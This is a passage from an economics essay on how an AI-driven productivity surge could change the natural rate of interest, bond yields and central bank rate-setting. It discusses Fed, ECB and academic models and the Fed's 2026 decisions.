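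Most of this disagreement is about which inflation rate to use. The policymakers' neutral policy rate was about 3.1 per cent, which is a real rate of 1.1 per cent plus the 2 per cent inflation target. If Cúrdia had also subtracted 2 per cent, he would have found policy almost exactly neutral. Officials who call policy "tight" or "loose" should therefore say which inflation rate they are using.

### Why the models recognise a surge late

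Laubach and Williams designed their model to respond only to very persistent changes. This keeps one unusual quarter from moving the estimate much, but it also makes the model slow to register a lasting jump. Suppose the estimate closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap to the true natural rate each quarter. It then closes 19 per cent of the original gap after one year, 46 per cent after three and 87 per cent after ten. With an aversion of 1, the natural rate rises by as much as growth does, so if growth jumps from 2 to 3 per cent, the estimate is still 0.8 points too low a year later. If growth jumps to 6 per cent, the estimate is 3.3 points too low after one year and 2.2 points too low after three. If growth jumps to 30 per cent, the estimate is about 23 points too low after one year.

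The Holston version was revised after the pandemic, when output swung so sharply that the original method stopped working. The newer version allows for some periods being noisier than others and gives less weight to surprises in the noisier ones. That was sensible in 2020, but in a real productivity surge a similar adjustment would further delay recognition of the surge.

Cúrdia proposes a medium-run natural rate, an average of his model's projections that gives most weight to the next five years. This measure fell nearly 5 points in the first year of the 2008 crisis and nearly 4 points in the pandemic, when the Holston estimate barely moved. He then simulated the US economy under different policy rules. If the Fed knew the true natural rate at every moment, following its short-run movements would work best. With realistic measurement errors, using the medium-run measure gave slightly better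 results for jobs, similar results for inflation and a steadier policy rate. Assuming a constant natural rate was worse than either. These results come from Cúrdia's own model, fitted to data since 1987, a period with nothing like a 6 or 30 per cent surge. Still, they suggest that a central bank facing a possible surge should not rely only on the slowest-moving estimates.

### What AI could change

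Philip Lane of the ECB's Executive Board argues in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that the natural rate would stay higher permanently only if AI speeds up innovation itself. If AI spreads through the economy and then levels off, the rate would eventually fall back.

A temporary boost to growth and a lasting one may look the same for some years. Suppose that AI raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent. With an aversion of 1, the natural rate rises from 3 to 4 per cent. If the boost ends after ten years, the rate returns to 3 per cent and averages 3.3 per cent over 30 years. If the boost lasts, the average is 4 per cent. During the first decade, a central bank could not use the current policy rate or output growth to tell which path the economy was on. The best indicator is the interest rate that investors expect ten or more years ahead, which should rise only if they expect faster growth to last.

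Firms' demand for capital can move the natural rate before any productivity gain arrives. Analysts told Reuters that heavy AI investment, together with government borrowing, had probably pushed it up already. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has modestly raised his long-run estimate because of higher productivity. But the effect of investment may later reverse. Lane describes a scenario in which optimism sets off a surge of investment and high interest rates. In that scenario, rates then fall sharply as capital becomes abundant and most income goes to its owners, who save much of it. A loss of confidence could also end the investment boom early.

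The natural rate could move in different directions in different economies. If the most profitable AI projects are in the United States and China, European savers may send their money there. Lane points out that Europe could then earn higher incomes from AI that it licenses from abroad while investing less at home, which would lower its natural rate. The ECB might need to cut rates while the Fed needed to raise them.

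Households may also save more because they fear losing their jobs or cannot tell who will gain from AI. If AI raises expected growth from 2 to 3 per cent and its standard deviation from 2 to 10 points, the natural rate barely changes under the longer Ramsey formula with an aversion of 2. Higher growth adds 2 points and greater uncertainty subtracts about 1.9. A falling labour share could also lower the rate. Lane concludes that the net effect is uncertain, which seems right for a moderate surge because the opposing effects are similar in size. At 30 per cent growth, uncertainty would have to be enormous to cancel the growth term.

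### Competition for wealth

In another theory, interest rates rise sharply before transformative AI arrives because people compete to own it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, assumes that AI will one day take over workers' tasks and that the income from those tasks will go to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of that income depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Maresca combines these assumptions with a standard growth model and published forecasts of when such AI will appear.

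Households in the model want to own capital partly for its normal return and partly for the claim on AI income that comes with it, so they keep buying it even when the normal return is low. Anyone who lends money gives up the capital it could have bought, so lenders demand a high interest rate. For example, if capital earns 3 per cent and the chance of a larger share of AI income is worth another 7 per cent a year, a lender will want about 10 per cent.

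In two of Maresca's baseline scenarios, the one-year interest rate is 9.85 and 16.34 per cent, compared with 3.05 and 3.07 per cent without the competition for wealth. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the assumption that wealth on the day of invention decides who gets the income afterwards. But governments might tax that income and share it out, or a few companies might keep most of it. In either case, ordinary saving would bring a much smaller advantage. Real interest rates today are far below 10 per cent, so investors either do not expect such a competition or think it is far off. The model is still a useful warning that a change in beliefs could raise the natural rate sharply without any change in productivity.

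### What bond yields can reveal about expected growth

If expected growth raises interest rates, long-term bond yields should reflect how much growth investors expect. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used this reasoning to test predictions that transformative AI is imminent. Hopes of rapid growth and fears that AI will kill everyone should both raise real yields, because both leave people with little reason to save. Bonds are therefore a better guide than shares, which might rise on hopes of growth but fall on fears of extinction. Real yields on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so the paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

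They also compared countries and found higher real interest rates where growth was higher and where forecasters expected higher growth. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the difference to the earlier studies' use of shorter-term interest rates or other measures of expected inflation. The link between growth and interest rates therefore has some support, but how strong it looks depends on the data.

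Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real yield was 2.75 per cent at the end of March 2026. That was its highest level in 20 to 25 years, but far below what the Ramsey formula implies for explosive growth. Long-term government bond yields have risen since. They rose during a sell-off in early September, and *The U.S. Economy* (Athreya, 2026), a New York Fed presentation from October, shows further increases. Halperin thinks yields can rule out a confident expectation of 30 per cent growth soon, but that an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect in them.

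Yields are also a poor guide to whether investors see a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond's price is an average over the futures investors think possible. If growth explodes, people will be so rich that a fixed payment in 30 years is worth almost nothing to them today, so nearly all of the bond's price comes from the futures in which growth stays normal. The table assumes that growth either stays at 2 per cent or jumps to 30 per cent after ten years, with an aversion of 1.

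| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 20 per cent chance of explosive growth adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yield. By Halperin's estimate, long-term interest rates have risen about 3.5 percentage points since their pandemic low, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. A central bank can therefore infer from low yields that investors are not counting on explosive growth, but not that they think it very unlikely.

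### Yields around AI releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simple theory, good news about AI should have raised yields, but long-term US government bond yields fell. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A comparison with randomly chosen dates showed that the falls were larger than chance would explain. The falls were also concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

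Taken literally, the model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would then have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, though the true total is smaller because some of the periods overlap. It is hard to believe that a series of AI advances persuaded investors that most future growth would disappear.

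Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, used much shorter periods of three days and tried to remove the premiums that investors demand for holding long-term or hard-to-sell bonds. Their four estimates of the natural rate had risen by an average of 1.16 points since their lows in 2020 and 2021. The estimates fell by a total of 0.28 points in the periods around 26 AI releases. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Fed meetings explained none of it. The evidence that AI releases lowered the natural rate is only moderately strong, since most of the results are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, from company earnings and spending plans, and three-day periods would miss that.

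Economists have offered several explanations for the falling yields, and each has different consequences for a central bank.

Yields may fall if AI enriches shareholders while other households fear for their incomes and buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. His two models therefore predict opposite effects on interest rates, depending on how people expect AI income to be shared. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, offers some indirect evidence that sharing matters. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If expectations of uneven gains explain the lower yields, the natural rate really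 is lower, and policy should take that into account.

Another possibility is that yields fell because AI makes government debt safer by raising future tax revenue. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth could lower government bond yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully priced it in. In that case, the natural rate might not have moved, and cutting rates because yields had fallen would be a mistake. An earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi study found that corporate bond yields fell about as much as government bond yields. This is some evidence against the explanation, because the gap between the two should have widened if only government debt had become safer.

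Investors may also not believe in rapid growth. Their reactions to AI releases show that they pay attention to AI, but not that they have judged its effects correctly. If they are wrong, the natural rate could rise quickly once they change their minds. Holders of old bonds would then suffer losses, and a central bank that had relied on yields to estimate the natural rate would be unprepared.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that economic growth can take different forms. The Ramsey formula treats growth as more of the same goods, which makes an extra dollar less valuable. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds ten healthy years to life, people may want to save for it, and an extra dollar could be worth more in the future than it is today.

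Experts who watch yields closely are wary of inferring the natural rate from them. The Teller Window (2025) reports that Williams has said risk and liquidity premiums distort market measures of it. Changes in those premiums may explain much of the recent rise in interest rates. Bloomberg's *Government Bonds’ Shrinking Appeal Has Cost, New York Fed Says* (2026) reports that New York Fed researchers think the main cause of the rise is that investors value government bonds less for their safety and ease of sale, which is not directly related to AI.

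### Signs that the estimate is wrong

The most direct check on an estimate of the natural rate is how the economy responds to the policy rate. If borrowing and spending stay strong at a rate that should restrain them, the natural rate is probably higher than the bank thinks. If hiring weakens and inflation drops below target at a rate the bank considers neutral, the natural rate is probably lower. After 2022, for instance, economic activity slowed much less than many models predicted when central banks raised rates steeply. *R-stars Across the Atlantic*, a study of the United States and the euro area, added information from bond yields to a standard model and found that the natural rate had risen much more than the standard version showed, so policy had been less tight than it appeared.

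The US figures for the summer of 2026 also suggest a natural rate above the lowest estimates. The real policy rate was about 0.6 per cent in August. Yet real consumer spending was 2.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, unemployment was about 4.2 per cent, and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3 per cent, according to Athreya. If the natural rate had been 0.5 per cent, policy would have been roughly neutral, and inflation should have been closer to target. But tariffs and earlier energy price rises were pushing up prices, so some of that inflation would have occurred whatever the natural rate was.

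## Setting the policy rate as the surge arrives

Once a central bank has estimates of the natural rate, inflation and the output gap, it can combine them in the Taylor rule. With a natural rate of 1 per cent, inflation of 3 per cent and no output gap, the rule gives

1 + 3 + ½ × (3 − 2) + 0 = 4.5 per cent

If people start to expect faster growth and the natural rate rises to 1.5 per cent, the policy rate should be 5 per cent. If the natural rate stays at 1 per cent and cheaper production brings inflation down to 2 per cent, the policy rate should be 3 per cent. If the natural rate rises to 1.5 per cent and inflation falls to 2 per cent, the policy rate should be 3.5 per cent.

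Central bankers mostly accept that a productivity surge can both lower inflation and raise the natural rate, but they disagree about which change comes first and which is larger. Under the rule, a one-point fall in inflation lowers the policy rate by 1.5 points, while a one-point rise in the natural rate raises it by one point. If both happen together, the policy rate falls by half a point. The order also matters. If an investment boom first raises the natural rate to 1.5 per cent and inflation to 3.5 per cent, the rule gives a policy rate of 5.75 per cent. When the new capacity arrives and inflation drops to 2 per cent, it gives 3.5 per cent. The bank would have to raise its rate by more than a point and then cut it by more than two in response to the same surge.

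### The Chicago Fed simulations

In September 2026 the Chicago Fed published simulations that estimate the size of the two effects. They use a simple New Keynesian model, a standard type in which wages and prices adjust slowly. Households work, consume, and can save or borrow at the interest rate the central bank sets. The model has no capital, so firms' output is hours worked multiplied by productivity. The central bank follows a Taylor rule with a natural rate that changes over time. This natural rate is the interest rate in a version of the model where wages and prices adjust immediately. In each simulation, TFP grows 1 percentage point a year faster than normal for ten years.

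If the surge is unanticipated, people expect every quarter that productivity growth will return to normal in the next one, so they have no reason to spend ahead of their income and the natural rate doesn't change. Wages lag behind productivity, so firms' costs fall, inflation falls, and output rises above potential. The positive output gap alone would raise the policy rate, but the fall in inflation outweighs it, and the central bank cuts the rate by about 0.75 percentage points for as long as the surge lasts.

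If people fully anticipate the surge, inflation still falls by about as much. Firms know that their costs will drop and that they cannot change prices often, so they set lower prices from the start. But households want to spend more before their incomes rise, which raises the natural rate, and the central bank raises the policy rate by about 0.5 points. Inflation and the output gap are similar in the two simulations, so most of the 1.25-point difference must come from the natural rate.

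These results are for one extra point of growth. If the effects grew in proportion, a jump from 2 to 6 per cent growth would lead the central bank to cut its rate by 3 points if nobody expected the jump and raise it by 2 points if everyone did. For a jump to 30 per cent, it would have to cut by 21 points, which is impossible, or raise by 14. The model was not built for changes of that size, but the calculation shows how much more expectations matter when growth is fast.

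### The cost of waiting for inflation

In the anticipated case, the central bank raises its rate while inflation is below target. It would have trouble explaining this to the public, and might prefer to wait until inflation rises. The Chicago Fed economists simulated that choice by having the bank keep its old natural rate in the Taylor rule. In that simulation, inflation rises above target and stays there for about five years, the economy overheats much more, and the bank eventually has to set a higher rate than if it had raised it at the start.

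Under the Taylor rule, a bank that underestimates the natural rate by one point sets the real interest rate one point too low. The rule raises the real rate by only half a point for every point of inflation above target, so inflation has to overshoot by two points before the real rate is right. The table assumes that the natural rate is 1 per cent when growth is 2 per cent, and that it rises by one point for every extra point of growth that people expect.

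| Expected real growth | True natural rate | Policy rate if the bank adjusts at once | Inflation at which a bank that still assumes 1% gets the real rate right | Its policy rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 3% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 6% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 29% | 31% | 58% | 87% |

Any central bank would question its estimates as inflation climbed towards 58 per cent. But even in the 3 per cent case, a bank that waits ends up with a policy rate of 6 per cent when 4 per cent would have been enough.

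### Waller's objections

Austan Goolsbee first presented these simulations in May at the Hoover Institution. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor on the same panel, doubted that expecting to be richer makes people spend much more in practice. People get used to a certain standard of living and change it slowly, which economists call habit persistence. Many households also have no savings and cannot borrow, so they could not bring spending forward even if they wanted to.

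The Chicago Fed economists then added both features to the model. They set the strength of habits at 0.7, which roughly means that households judge their consumption against 70 per cent of what they consumed in the previous quarter. They also assumed that about a third of households spend everything they earn. In the anticipated case, the policy rate still rose with either change alone and with both together. It rose even when 99 per cent of households spent everything they earned, because the remaining 1 per cent could still save and the interest rate had to balance their plans.

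These tests answer the part of Waller's objection about the direction of the change, but not the main part, which was about its size. They also still assume that people know ten years of productivity growth in advance.

John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, thinks people usually learn much more slowly. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, Williams (2026) points out that forecasters took years to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s and the surge of the 1990s. In the New York Fed's model, if everyone recognises a lasting surge at once, hours worked fall and investment drops sharply, the opposite of what happened in past booms. If people in the model recognise the surge as slowly as they have historically, consumption and investment both grow faster, inflation falls for a sustained period, and real interest rates rise later.

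In the New York model, immediate recognition also limits the fall in inflation to less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the Chicago model, inflation falls by about the same amount whether or not recognition is immediate. A central bank therefore shouldn't rely on either model alone to forecast inflation.

The historical evidence that productivity surges are recognized slowly may not apply to AI, because businesses and investors have been expecting this one for years. Williams also found that real interest rates rise earlier when a new technology has to be built into new equipment. He declined to speculate about AI, but it needs a great deal of new equipment, so rates could rise early even if households are slow to change their spending.

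### What happens if the gains never arrive

The Chicago and New York simulations assume that productivity rises. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) also considers what happens if it does not. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan used a larger model, with investment and a government, in which households and firms become convinced that TFP will be much higher in a year. They immediately spend more, although productivity has not yet risen. Output growth and inflation rise, and the Fed raises its policy rate.

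If the gains arrive on time, inflation falls back towards 2 per cent, the Fed can cut rates, and investment keeps growing quickly. If they do not arrive, output and investment growth drop abruptly. Inflation stays high because demand has built up and capacity has not, so the Fed has to keep rates above normal in a weak economy.

The two paths are identical for the first three quarters, so the Fed cannot tell which one it is on. Raising rates early is the better choice on both. When the economists had the Fed hold its rate constant, output and inflation jumped more. Inflation also stayed above target after the gains arrived, because the gains raised the natural rate and so made the unchanged policy rate even looser.

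Inflation rises at first in this model but falls in the Chicago one, probably because productivity gains begin immediately in the Chicago model and a year later in this one. The economy in 2026 is somewhere between the two, since output per hour has accelerated but most of the gains investors are paying for are still to come.

In the model, productivity growth does not depend on monetary policy, but in reality higher interest rates might slow the building of data centres and the adoption of AI. The Fed would then be delaying the productivity gains it expects. That could weaken the case for raising rates early.

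### Where policymakers disagree

Before he became Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh made the best-known case that AI would allow low interest rates, comparing the present to the 1990s. Cingari (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that Warsh was more cautious by his confirmation hearing in April, where he warned that policymakers could not yet count on the productivity gains.

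In office, Warsh has kept AI's promise separate from current rate decisions. In *In Our Time* (2026), his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, he left open whether and when AI will raise productivity. He said that the recommendations of his AI task force would have "no bearing" on present rate decisions and that the Fed's main concern should be prices. He also rejected mechanical use of the Taylor rule, arguing that economists do not understand the economy well enough. Harris, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, suspects that Warsh has stopped arguing openly for cuts but still accepts the reasoning behind that argument, and notes that the task force's leaders share Warsh's optimism.

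Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed calls himself an optimist about AI too, but he argues that the central bank should restrain demand now and cut rates later if the productivity gains appear. He also rejects the idea that cheap credit would speed up innovation enough to lower inflation on balance. For that to happen, the technology would have to work, low policy rates would have to meaningfully increase investment in it, and the public would have to keep believing that inflation will return to target. If that belief faded, lenders would demand higher long-term rates, which would hurt investment anyway.

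Goolsbee worries that people are already spending the expected gains. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports that he calls this "counting-the-chickens" behaviour. Examples include a data-centre project that outbids others for air-conditioning contractors and an investor who buys a boat after Nvidia's shares rise. Philip Lane of the ECB is less sure that households will spend early. He thinks they will learn how AI affects their incomes only as it happens, and that many will hold back because they do not know whether they will gain or lose. If so, the early push on inflation would be much weaker.

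So far, US data support Goolsbee more on firms than on households. In August, Warsh said that investment in equipment and intangible assets had grown about 9 per cent over the year, and he attributed more than half of the year's growth in business investment to AI. Real consumer spending had risen a little over 2 per cent, which is healthy but does not suggest that households expect to be far richer. Lane's doubts about households therefore do not remove the upward pressure, because much of it comes from companies.

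Other policymakers focus on the longer-term effect on the natural rate. Michael Barr said in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Philip Jefferson was "cautiously optimistic" about the economy that month in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026). Bloomberg's *Fed’s Jefferson Says Productivity Growth Can Help Curb Inflation* (2026) reports that he thought strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down to 2 per cent. By November he expected that help only later, though he still thought that lasting productivity growth would tend to raise interest rates.

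In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI may not raise productivity much, just as smartphones produced no visible gain in the productivity figures after 2007. Meanwhile, data centres have caused a shortage that roughly tripled the price of memory chips. If AI does succeed, he argues, heavy investment will keep interest rates high, as it did in the 1990s. His case is stronger for the present than for the long run, when a falling labour share or greater uncertainty could hold the natural rate down.

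Warsh's original argument could still prove right, but it depends on falling inflation, and in 2026 US inflation has not fallen enough to justify rate cuts. AI is probably not the main reason. Cingari reports that Goldman Sachs expected higher electricity costs to add 0.2 percentage points to US inflation in 2026, while Warsh put inflation 1.7 points above target in August. Chips and other equipment also add to inflation, but tariffs and the energy costs of the war with Iran probably matter more.

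### What the Fed did in 2026

The Fed cut rates in 2024 and 2025, then held its policy rate at 3.50 to 3.75 per cent until the autumn of 2026. It left the rate unchanged in June, at Warsh's first meeting as chairman (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady amid resurgent inflation*, 2026), and again in July, when the rate-setting committee was divided (CNA, *Warsh vows not to 'waver' on inflation*, 2026).

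By late August, inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was 3.7 per cent over twelve months and an annualised 4.1 per cent over six. Price rises were widespread, with about 54 per cent of the goods and services in the index up by more than 3 per cent in a year, compared with 32 per cent in the two decades before the pandemic. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reports that the Fed raised the policy rate to 3.75 to 4.00 per cent on 16 September, its first increase in more than three years.

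In October the Fed held the rate again, though Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted another quarter-point rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). The *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) shows why the decision was close. Growth had strengthened and business investment was probably rising at a double-digit rate. Credit had tightened for some borrowers since September, but Warsh was "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight. Inflation then accelerated in October. Rugaber writes that the new figures led many of Warsh's colleagues to signal support for more increases, and Schneider reports expectations of another quarter-point rise at the 8–9 December meeting.

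Even after the September increase, the Fed's rate was lower than the Taylor rule implies. With no output gap, a natural rate of 1 per cent and the summer's core inflation of 3 per cent, the rule gives 4.5 per cent. With inflation of 3.7 per cent, it gives about 5.6 per cent. At 3 per cent inflation, the actual rate fits the rule only if the natural rate is about 0.4 per cent, which is below nearly all current estimates. Departing from the rule can be justified because higher rates do not increase the supply of oil and a war may end. But the Fed was not holding back an AI boom with unusually high rates.

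### The position of other central banks

The ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan face the same technology but have different economies and duties. Europe has far less AI investment than the United States, but it pays world prices for chips and energy. Lane cites an extreme scenario in which gas supplies all the electricity for AI data centres and European gas prices rise by about 9 per cent, with the data centres accounting for 2 points of the rise. More expensive imports could raise European inflation while weak domestic investment lowered the natural rate. The Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 3.25 per cent for an economy with 2.5 per cent inflation and a natural rate of 0.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one with 3 per cent inflation and a natural rate of 1.5 per cent.

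Lane's answer to this uncertainty is to let incoming data guide each decision. Cingari reports that since late 2022 ECB staff have had help with this from a machine-learning model with about 60 indicators, which twice in 2025 correctly predicted that core inflation would exceed official projections.

Legal duties would matter most if AI raised unemployment while inflation was still above target, because the Fed could then give jobs more weight than the ECB or the Bank of England could. The Bank of England would need the government's agreement to let prices fall as productivity rose. The Bank of Japan's main difficulty is that its policy rate was below zero until March 2024. It has had less time than the others to build up room for cuts, so an unexpected surge that lowered inflation could quickly bring its rate back to the zero lower bound.

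### Too easy or too tight

A central bank that sets its rate too low will see strong borrowing, rising prices for scarce inputs and then broader inflation. A modest rate increase may be enough to control inflation if the bank acts early, but once people expect high inflation, reducing it can require a severe recession, as it did under Volcker.

Weak hiring, unused capacity and inflation below target are signs that the policy rate is too high. Some of the harm is hard to see, because nobody counts the factories that firms decided not to build. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argues that tight policy based on outdated models would mean less equipment, less housing and slower productivity growth. A central bank can cut rates as quickly as it raised them, and firms can often make postponed investments later. But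 people who have been out of work for years may not regain their old prospects, and the bank can't keep cutting once rates reach the zero lower bound.

With inflation well above target, low unemployment and a policy rate near 4 per cent, the Fed in late 2026 faces a greater risk from setting the rate too low than too high. It has room to reverse a mistaken increase, while a rate that is too low could prolong inflation that has already been above target for more than five years. The balance of risks would change if inflation fell below 2 per cent and unemployment rose.

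Delays make both errors harder to avoid. Changes in interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation. Suppose that demand is 2 per cent above what the economy can produce and keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. If capacity grows 3 per cent a year, it catches up in two years, so a rate increase has time to help. At 6 per cent it catches up in six months, and at 30 per cent in one. The increase would then do most of its work after the shortage had ended. (If people expect the surge, demand will grow faster too and the shortage will last longer, which is why the bank cannot simply ignore it.)

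If demand starts equal to capacity and keeps growing 2 per cent a year, a year of 6 per cent growth in capacity leaves about 4 per cent of capacity unused. A year of 30 per cent growth leaves more than a fifth unused. Under the Taylor rule, a gap of 8 per cent is enough to take the policy rate from 4 per cent to zero, even before counting any fall in inflation. That gap takes over two years to open if capacity grows 6 per cent a year, but only about four months if it grows 30 per cent. By the time the bank saw the gap in the data, the gap could already be large enough to use up all of the bank's rate cuts.

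A central bank could shorten the delay by announcing what would make it raise or cut rates, because mortgage rates and bond yields move as soon as investors change their expectations. Warsh is moving the Fed away from such guidance. He argues that it may have slowed the response to inflation in 2021, and that investors should form their own view of the economy. His position is reasonable when growth is 2 or 3 per cent and the Fed has time to correct itself. He is also cutting the number of rate-setting meetings from eight a year to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. With six meetings a year, an economy growing 30 per cent annually would expand by about 4.5 per cent between decisions.

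## Supporting jobs and spending when income moves from wages to capital

A productivity surge raises the amount an economy can produce, but firms will produce more only if they can sell it. Most households rely on wages to pay for what they buy. If AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income, total spending can fall short of capacity. The central bank can then cut its policy rate to encourage spending, but the cuts may raise inflation, and the bank does not control who receives the income from AI.

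### How automation can cause a slump

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. AI increases the share of tasks that machines can do, and wages adjust slowly. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake, and they save a larger share as they get richer.

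In their numerical example, output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Suppose that the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged:

1. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40 to 43 per cent. In this model, capital's share of income equals its share of tasks, so the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent.
2. Workers spend all their income, so they buy 57 per cent of whatever the economy produces. Owners' consumption and firms' investment have to buy the other 43 per cent.
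3. At an unchanged interest rate, owners' consumption and investment depend only on how much capital earns. Together they came to 40 before, and they still do.
4. Output therefore settles at the level where 43 per cent of it equals 40, which is 93.

Output falls by 7 per cent, from 100 to 93, although the economy could eventually produce 10 per cent more with everyone in work. Owners still receive 40, but workers' income drops from 60 to 53. The model's parameters imply that employment falls by about 13 per cent. Each firm automates to cut its wage costs and sell more, but workers were spending those wages on other firms' products.

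If the central bank keeps everyone employed instead, firms invest in the new technology and output rises to 110. Workers then receive 57 per cent of that, or about 63, more than they started with. Their consumption still falls in the early years, because the labour share drops before firms have built the new machines.

Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers speculative and do not predict a slump. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up innovation, which could raise spending by making people expect higher incomes.

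### Inflation first, low interest rates later

In this model, keeping everyone employed raises inflation at first. In the first year, the labour share falls by 1.5 points while output at full employment rises by less than half a per cent. Firms will hire the displaced workers for the remaining tasks only if labour becomes cheaper, so real wages have to fall by about 2 per cent. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise by about 2 per cent instead. If the central bank held prices steady, employment would fall by about 4 per cent in that year. Inflation later drops slightly below target, after new machines make workers more productive.

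In the Chicago Fed's simulations, by contrast, a productivity surge lowered inflation from the start, because workers became more productive and no tasks moved to machines. A central bank therefore needs to know whether AI is mainly helping workers or replacing them, which productivity figures alone will not show.

The natural rate rises while firms compete for funds to build machines. Once the machines are in place, the lower labour share holds consumption down, and the natural rate settles about 0.8 points below where it began. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams showing that the natural rate and the labour share have tended to move together, though this does not prove that one causes the other.

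To study the zero lower bound, Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds initially yield 0.5 per cent after inflation. The natural rate then falls slightly below zero. The central bank in their model cannot lower its rate that far, so spending stays too low, firms invest less, and the economy loses productive capacity as well as jobs.

Their limit is stricter than the one most central banks face. With expected inflation of 2 per cent, a policy rate of zero gives a real rate of −2 per cent. If the natural rate starts at 1 per cent, it would have to fall by 3 percentage points before the bank could cut no further. If the natural rate fell in proportion to the labour share, that would take a fall of about 11 percentage points in the labour share.

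### One interest rate for two labour markets

AI will probably affect some industries long before others. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Bank of Canada economists Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) divide the economy into two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. That sector accounts for 30 per cent of spending. The economists assume that money wages cannot fall and that workers cannot change sector, and define the sectoral wedge as the gap between the policy rates that would bring full employment in each sector.

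In one model, two kinds of AI are sized to add the same output at full employment. Augmentation makes workers 3 per cent more productive at their existing tasks, while automation raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 30 to 34 per cent. The sector unaffected by AI needs a policy rate of about 4.2 per cent in both cases. The AI sector needs about 2.7 per cent under augmentation and 0.8 per cent under automation, so the gap between the two sectors' rates is 1.48 points under augmentation and 3.34 points under automation. A cut of 3.34 points from the Fed's November 2026 rate would leave the policy rate near 0.5 per cent.

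An interest rate between the two leaves some unemployment in the AI sector and some inflation in the other. Reducing the national unemployment rate by one percentage point raises inflation by about 2 percentage points under either kind of AI. Automation is harder to deal with because it causes more unemployment and inflation to begin with.

Augmentation reduces employment because firms need fewer workers for the same output and are slow to cut prices, so customers don't buy enough extra to keep everyone busy. With automation, all the firms also want more machines at once, which drives up the cost of using them and raises the sector's prices.

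The wedge depends on how easily prices, workers and capital adjust:

| Version of the model | Wedge under augmentation (points) | Wedge under automation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Workers can change sector freely | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Capital can change sector freely | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Firms can change prices freely | 0 | 5.99 |

The main version probably exaggerates the problem, since some workers can change industry. The large drop in the second row suggests that helping workers retrain and move could greatly help monetary policy.

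The model also shows how headline inflation can mislead. If AI spreads to 70 per cent of the economy and lowers prices there by 2 per cent, while prices elsewhere rise 5 per cent, overall inflation is about 0.1 per cent. A central bank that watched only that figure would miss the strain between the two sectors. Under automation, prices rise in both sectors, so the strain is easier to see in the headline figure.

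### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) alarmed investors in February 2026 with a much darker story. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, which the investment research firm presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. For example, one company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver. Workers who lose income spend less, so companies sell less and respond by automating more.

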